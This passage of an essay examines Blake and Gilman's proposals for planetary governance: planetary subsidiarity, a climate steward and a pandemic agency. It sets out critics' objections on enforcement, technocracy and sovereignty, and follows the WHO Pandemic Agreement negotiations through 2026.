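Blake's *It's Oil That Makes LA Boil* (2024) focuses more on what technology lets people see. He grew up in Los Angeles without realising that it was an oil town, partly because the industry hides its wells. At least fifty operate inside a fake office block with no windows or roof, and forty more inside a tower that evokes a synagogue.

Greenhouse gases are even harder to see. To explain how anyone knows about their effects, Blake uses "planetary sapience", a term the philosopher Benjamin Bratton introduced in Noema in 2021. It refers to how the Earth comes to be known as a whole through sensors, satellites and computers. Even people in the Arctic, where the effects are severe, cannot tell from experience that the whole planet is warming. Scientists needed satellites, ice cores and computer models to establish this, so Bratton calls knowledge of climate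 change "an epistemological accomplishment of planetary-scale computation."

Blake's example is MethaneSAT, a satellite that the Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity, launched in March 2024 with the New Zealand Space Agency and other partners. Methane is colourless, odourless and about 30 times as potent as carbon dioxide over a century, so leaks from oil and gas fields can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. The satellite could detect an excess of three parts per billion, estimate emissions for each square kilometre and return to a site every three or four days. The charity planned to publish the data free within days, so that regulators and the public could check on oil companies without the companies' permission.

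MethaneSAT lasted about fifteen months, though the Environmental Defense Fund had hoped for five years of data. The charity lost contact with it on 20 June 2025 and announced on 1 July that the satellite had lost power and was probably beyond recovery. Other satellites still track methane, so the loss was only a setback, but planetary sapience evidently depends on machines that can fail and on people willing to replace them.

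Even working satellites do not stop methane leaks on their own. Blake admits that "revelations haven't yet spurred sufficient action", and the UN Environment Programme's figures support this. The programme reported in *An Eye on Methane* (2024) that it had sent governments and companies about 1,200 notices of large leaks over two years and that only 1% had brought a response. A year later it reported a response rate of 12%, an improvement that still left most alerts unanswered.

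Blake finds some hope in a 2023 ordinance that bans new drilling in Los Angeles County and phases out existing wells within two decades. He calls it "local political action built upon planetary sapience," but regrets that it spares most of the Inglewood Oil Field, the country's largest urban oil complex. He seems to give planetary sapience too much credit. Some residents live 125 feet from active drilling, and Blake himself lists the harm that nearby wells do to lungs, hearts and pregnancies, so these residents have reason to want the wells closed even without satellite data.

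The 2022 and 2024 essays are consistent. In the first, Blake criticises people who expect inventions to replace politics. In the second, he praises instruments that inform politics but concedes that information has not been enough. He is more positive about technology in 2024, calling planetary sapience "an engine of revelation", but he does not expect it to save people.

Noema's editor-in-chief, Gardels, comes closer to that expectation in *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, where he welcomes two AI systems as early steps. Google's Earth AI is meant to answer questions such as which Indian cities have the most vulnerable people at risk of flooding. Microsoft's Aurora predicts air quality, ocean waves and cyclone tracks better than existing forecasts, using a fraction of the computing power. Gardels hopes that human, machine and Earth intelligences might one day merge and restore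 the planet's balance, which he associates with Gilman's use of "planetary sapience". Better forecasts are valuable, but people still have to build the flood defences and cut the emissions.

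## How the book revised the proposal, and the objections it met, 2024 to 2026

Blake and Gilman started on a book in early 2021, around the time the essay appeared, and a year later they were stuck. In March 2022 the Rockefeller Foundation gave them a residency at its Bellagio Center in Italy. Gilman credits the residency with getting the manuscript finished. They also tried the argument on residents from other fields, including public health, whose reactions he called "almost universally positive," though reviewers were later more critical.

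At that stage the book's subtitle was *Governing in the Planetary Age*, the same as the essay's title. Stanford University Press published *Children of a Modest Star* in April 2024 with the subtitle *Planetary Thinking for an Age of Crises*. The new subtitle suits the book, because Blake and Gilman devote several chapters to the history of ideas and institutions and offer their designs as "provocations to spark imagination". In praise quoted on the publisher's page, the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson welcomes "plans that can be put to use right now". Blake and Gilman are more cautious, writing in their introduction that governments are unlikely to adopt these proposals "any time soon". The Aeon essay is their short version of the argument.

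### A goal for subsidiarity

In 2021, Blake and Gilman wanted each issue handled at the level that could resolve it most adequately, but they didn't say what counted as adequate. The book supplies a goal, which is to promote habitability and the flourishing of many species. Under "planetary subsidiarity", authority over an issue goes to the smallest-scale institution that can govern it well enough to promote that goal. They call Earth habitable if complex life in general can live well on it. They prefer habitability to sustainability, which they think treats nature as a stock of resources for people to harvest responsibly.

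The goal changes who holds power as well as what they should aim for. Suppose a town competently drains a marsh to build houses. Under the 2021 principle, the town has handled a local matter. If migrating birds depend on the marsh, the town has failed under planetary subsidiarity, and a larger institution may step in. Since most uses of land affect other species, the revised principle could shift a good deal of power to larger institutions, although Blake and Gilman present it as a way to maximise local control.

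Blake and Gilman are less clear about how much other species count when their interests conflict with people's. They call their vision "at once generous and selfish", because harm to other species eventually harms people too. That is often true, but not always. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, mostly young African children, and geneticists may soon be able to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry it. The goal of multispecies flourishing doesn't determine whether they should. Blake and Gilman do give an example of how nature can have a voice. In New Zealand, representatives of the Whanganui River sit on the board that manages its watershed, though this doesn't establish how much weight the river's interests should carry.

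Blake and Gilman draw on the theory of David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar who published *A Working Peace System* in 1943. Mitrany distrusted schemes for world federation. He proposed functionalism instead, under which governments would gradually give up sovereignty by creating separate agencies for practical tasks such as transport and giving each the powers its task required. Blake and Gilman's single-purpose institutions follow this pattern closely. But countries mostly benefited from joining in the tasks Mitrany had in mind, since a country that won't coordinate its railways with its neighbours' loses traffic. A country that refuses to cut emissions keeps its cheap fuel and still benefits from everyone else's cuts. Functionalism therefore explains the shape of planetary institutions much better than why governments would create them.

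### Two agencies

The 2021 essay named four planetary bodies without designing any, and the book sketches two. One, the Planetary Atmospheric Steward, would combine the knowledge of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, with the power to set binding limits on net greenhouse gas emissions for governments at every level. The IPCC lacks that power. Blake described the Steward to Karch as "an IPCC with teeth".

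The book gives the Planetary Pandemic Agency more duties. In passages that Gardels quotes, the agency would monitor the places where diseases can pass from animals to people, including cleared forests, the wildlife trade and industrial livestock farms, and act there before an epidemic starts. In an emergency, it would tell national and local governments when to activate their pandemic plans. It would also lead the development, manufacture and distribution of vaccines.

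This is hard to reconcile with a principle that forbids larger institutions to do what smaller ones can. Companies and national governments developed COVID-19 vaccines quickly but did badly at getting doses to poor countries, so distribution is the part that best justifies a planetary agency. The preventive work is probably worthwhile, but an agency that can intervene in how the world raises animals and clears forests has a broad remit.

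Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the climate body, the Atmospheric Steward, allows 30 billion next year. If every country must cut its emissions by a quarter, a rich country that emits 400 million tonnes has to cut 100 million. Its parliament might cut 60 million from power stations, 30 million from transport and 10 million from farming, and use general taxation to compensate coal miners. A city told to cut at least 2 million tonnes could choose how to do it, for example with electric buses or better insulation.

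These figures depend on the rule that each country cuts its emissions by a quarter. If the Steward gave each of the world's 8 billion people an equal share, 3.75 tonnes, the rich country could emit only 187.5 million tonnes. It would have to cut 212.5 million, more than twice as much as under the first rule. A poor country with the same population and emissions of 50 million tonnes would have to cut 12.5 million under the first rule but could nearly quadruple its emissions under the second. No national parliament can choose between these two rules for the world.

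Carbon is also the simplest case, because a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. Nordblad (2025) points out in *Governing the Miracle* that biologists have never found a comparable unit for biodiversity, and that nobody can replace the Amazon with a forest elsewhere. Perhaps for this reason, Blake and Gilman don't outline a biodiversity institution, though they asked for one in 2021 and still mention one in the book.

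### "Where are the guns?"

Near the end of the book, Blake and Gilman list questions they have not answered. One comes from a friend who kept asking them, "Where are the guns?" Others are who would pay for planetary institutions and what would happen if other governments refused to carry out those institutions' decisions. Blake told Karch in 2026 that he still had no easy answer on enforcement, though he offered nuclear inspection as a model.

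The Atmospheric Steward may not need armed force to enforce its decisions. The European Union has no army, yet its members usually obey its laws because membership is worth a great deal to them. In 2021 the EU's highest court fined Poland €500,000 a day for refusing to suspend coal mining at Turów, near the Czech border. When Poland wouldn't pay, the European Commission deducted the money from funds it owed the country, but Poland never stopped the mining. If the EU could not halt work at one mine, even with large sums to withhold, the Atmospheric Steward would struggle to make China or the United States close hundreds. At a minimum, it would need control over money or markets that governments wanted, which Blake and Gilman don't give it.

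### Rule by experts

In their 2021 essay, Blake and Gilman promised more legitimacy, mainly through stronger local government. In the book, they make what they call an "unapologetic call for empowering technocracy", or government by experts. The two positions are compatible, since local government would still gain power and the experts are supposed to answer to "new forms of democratic publics." But Blake and Gilman don't describe those publics or say who would appoint the experts.

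Even Gardels, who admires the book, presses Blake and Gilman on legitimacy. He thinks authority is legitimate only if people share a worldview, consent to broad goals and can hold officials accountable, and he notes that the two concentrate on sovereignty rather than democracy. His own model is the American Progressive Era around 1900, when several states let citizens propose laws and recall politicians while expert commissions regulated railways and utilities. That model is reasonable for a state or a country, where voters could replace the politicians who had created the commissions, but there is no planetary electorate to do the same.

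Alex Trembath, who reviewed the book for City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, asks which experts would rule. He recalls that Gilman told a 2017 conference, "We don't need better publics. We need better elites." Trembath expects the jobs to go to secretive epidemiologists and to Earth scientists who oppose economic growth. He adds that Gilman thinks COVID-19 probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, in which case the pandemic began among the sort of specialists a pandemic agency might hire. Trembath's prediction about who would get the jobs is a guess, but choosing and controlling these people is a real problem. In a shorter follow-up, he compares the proposal to a *South Park* joke that Gilman likes to use, in which gnomes plan to collect underpants and make a profit, with only a question mark for the step in between. The proposal's missing step is how to find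 trustworthy elites and keep them under democratic control.

Better experts would not settle what to aim for. Trembath is right that climate damage grows with the temperature rather than suddenly beginning at 1.5 or 2 degrees of warming. Anyone who sets a limit must therefore weigh that damage against the cost of avoiding it, including the cost to poor countries that want cheap energy. Scientists can estimate both, but they have no special authority on how to trade one against the other. Many democracies give their central banks independence for a similar reason, the banks' expertise, but elected legislatures set the banks' goals and can change them. Blake and Gilman could adopt that arrangement if their proposal included a legislature to set the goals.

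Nordblad doubts that the experts know enough. Blake and Gilman want each institution to have "just enough authority" for its problem, but she argues that nobody can determine the right amount of power over systems that science only partly understands. Her example is Biosphere 2, a sealed structure in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993 among miniature forests, farmland and an ocean. Oxygen fell from 21% to 14% of the air, and 19 of the 25 vertebrate species and all the pollinators died out.

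The experiment is good evidence that people can't build a substitute for the Earth, but weaker evidence against an emissions cap, because people can stop adding carbon dioxide to the air without knowing how to manage an atmosphere. Nordblad's doubts apply more strongly to solar geoengineering, which she says the book hints at as a future prospect. They also support her preference, taken from the philosopher Dale Jamieson, for institutions with safety margins and some redundancy. Having several overlapping bodies might be wiser than having one per problem, but they might also be harder to keep within narrow limits.

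### Security, territory and local tyranny

Dalby's criticisms in the roundtable by Sluga and colleagues are friendlier. He notes that the book hardly mentions national security, but he finds the omission useful because he sees rivalry between states as part of the problem. Blake and Gilman reply that the concept of "planetary security" needs development and that armies can't deter viruses. They also accept that human conflicts would continue, which damages their case more than they suggest. A government that fears its neighbour will want steel, fuel and a strong economy, and it will be slow to obey a climate body that its neighbour might defy.

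Dalby suspects that Blake and Gilman have let the nation-state back into a scheme meant to reduce its importance, because they still picture government as control of larger or smaller territories. He says that airline safety, radio frequencies and vaccination depend on common practices, and that scale may be the wrong way to think about them. Blake and Gilman agree that they could examine their assumptions more carefully, but they defend territory as "a feature, not a bug", since people have bodies and live in particular places. This is a good defence of local government but a weaker one of planetary institutions, which would be remote from any particular place.

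Dalby also warns that local rule may mean rule by reactionaries, petty tyrants or property developers. Blake and Gilman reply that if a local institution fails to govern for habitability, authority should pass to a larger one. That would deal with a bad council, but someone would have to decide that it had failed, and whoever did so could take power from any government below. This is very like the final authority that Blake and Gilman want to abolish. In the EU, which also has a principle of subsidiarity, judges settle such disputes. Blake and Gilman don't say in their reply who would settle them for the planet.

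### Disagreements about the premises

Sabine Selchow, a researcher at the European University Institute, objects to the book's starting point. Blake and Gilman treat climate change as a problem of unusual size, which better science and larger institutions can manage. Selchow draws on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who saw such dangers as side effects of modern industry's success. On that view, institutions built on the same modern assumptions tend to reproduce the problem, so people first need a new language for describing the world.

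Blake and Gilman answer that their aim is practical, and agree with Marx on the need to change the world as well as interpret it. They have read the critics of modern science whom Selchow recommends, and observe that neither Bruno Latour's "Parliament of Things" nor Donna Haraway's vision of living well with a dog has reduced emissions. *Children of a Modest Star* hasn't reduced them so far either. But Blake and Gilman have the stronger argument, because they at least describe an institution that could order emissions cuts, while Selchow doesn't explain how a new language would reduce emissions.

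Selchow makes a more specific complaint about originality. According to her, Erle Ellis, an environmental scientist who reviewed the book in *Science* in 2024, had already remarked that Blake and Gilman don't always make clear how long others have been discussing these ideas. They concede that they didn't write an academic book, which is a fair point about genre but doesn't answer the complaint that they give too little credit to earlier work.

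Nordblad objects mainly to what the book omits. She finds it "notably polite on global capital" and connects this with the Berggruen Institute, which the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen funds and runs. She even says that the book reconciles planetary thinking with the interests of the billionaire class. The omission is real, but her explanation is doubtful, since a body with power to cap emissions would cost owners of oil, steel and airlines a great deal of money. Blake was more critical in 2026, when he told Karch that a planetary outlook began to form around 1970 but lost to neoliberalism, with its vision of an Earth free of tariffs, regulation and "pesky things like taxes". Yet when Karch asked why climate diplomacy had failed, Blake named anthropocentrism and national sovereignty as the root causes, not the economy.

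### Sovereignty and the pandemic agreement

Trembath thinks Blake and Gilman exaggerate the failure of nation-states. He points out that emissions are falling in rich countries, even counting those from producing their imports, and that national governments achieved this. That is true, but there was no planetary institution to compare them with, and their pledges remain far too weak. The eradication of smallpox supports his case better. Blake cites it as a success of people working at every scale, from WHO headquarters to village leaders. It was also a success for the WHO as an institution of member states, which could not give orders to any government.

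By 2026, Blake was giving international cooperation more credit than he and Gilman had in Aeon. He told Karch that, in the case of the ozone layer, "the international system came together to solve a planetary-scale problem". He also wants ordinary diplomats to consider carbon and biodiversity alongside GDP, which would require no new institution.

Events have begun to test a prediction in the Aeon essay. The essay opens with governments' failure to finish a pandemic treaty in time for the May 2024 World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members. Blake and Gilman blamed sovereignty, which Republican senators in the United States and the British government had both invoked. They allowed that diplomats might yet agree on a treaty, but predicted that as long as sovereignty stayed sacrosanct, "they will never be able to effectively govern" pandemics.

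The Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. But governments did so by postponing the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. Countries can't ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, so it does not yet bind anyone. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still working out what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and what a country must do when it finds one. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to have the annex ready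 for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The agreement leaves sovereignty intact, because its text denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Blake and Gilman were therefore right about the kind of treaty governments would accept. Nobody can judge whether the agreement can be effective until it is in force.

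Sovereignty also explains only part of the delay. Poorer countries fear that they will hand over samples and rich countries will then hoard the vaccines, a fear that Blake and Gilman consider justified. A planetary agency would have to settle the same dispute. Sovereignty even helps poorer countries, because it lets them withhold samples. Indonesia did this with bird flu in 2007, after concluding that it would not be able to afford vaccines made from its own viruses. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a system in which manufacturers promise a share of pandemic flu vaccines and other supplies in return for access to samples. An agency that could collect samples anywhere would deprive poorer countries of this leverage. Blake and Gilman's plan for the agency to distribute vaccines itself might compensate them, but only if they trusted it more than they trust rich countries now.

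### Planetary nationalism

Blake and Gilman admit they have no plan for creating their planetary system. They rely on new ideas, political struggle and, probably, a catastrophe. They note that Kant proposed a federation of free states in 1795, and that it took two world wars to produce the League of Nations and the UN.

Better knowledge of the planet may not push politics in the direction Blake and Gilman want. In *The New Planetary Nationalism*, a Noema essay from the early months of Donald Trump's second term, Shoshitaishvili and Sideris argue that awareness of a shared planet does not necessarily make people cosmopolitan. Jordan Bardella, now president of France's far-right National Rally, said in 2019 that borders are "the environment's greatest ally." Russian officials noted in a 2020 plan that warming could open vast areas of their country to farming. American politicians and technology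 investors are interested in Greenland partly because its minerals are becoming easier to reach. Shoshitaishvili and Sideris see the same nationalism in Silicon Valley's talk of beating China at AI, which makes it harder to agree on shared rules for the technology.

They want planetary institutions as much as Blake and Gilman do, which makes their objection more telling. Russia is the hardest case. Its officials may be wrong about the benefits of warming, since thawing ground is already damaging Russian buildings and pipelines. If so, better science might change their minds. But if a country does stand to gain, more knowledge will make it more determined to resist a planetary carbon limit. Catastrophes don't reliably bring governments together either. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and by Gilman's own account, policy-makers responded by retreating to the national level.
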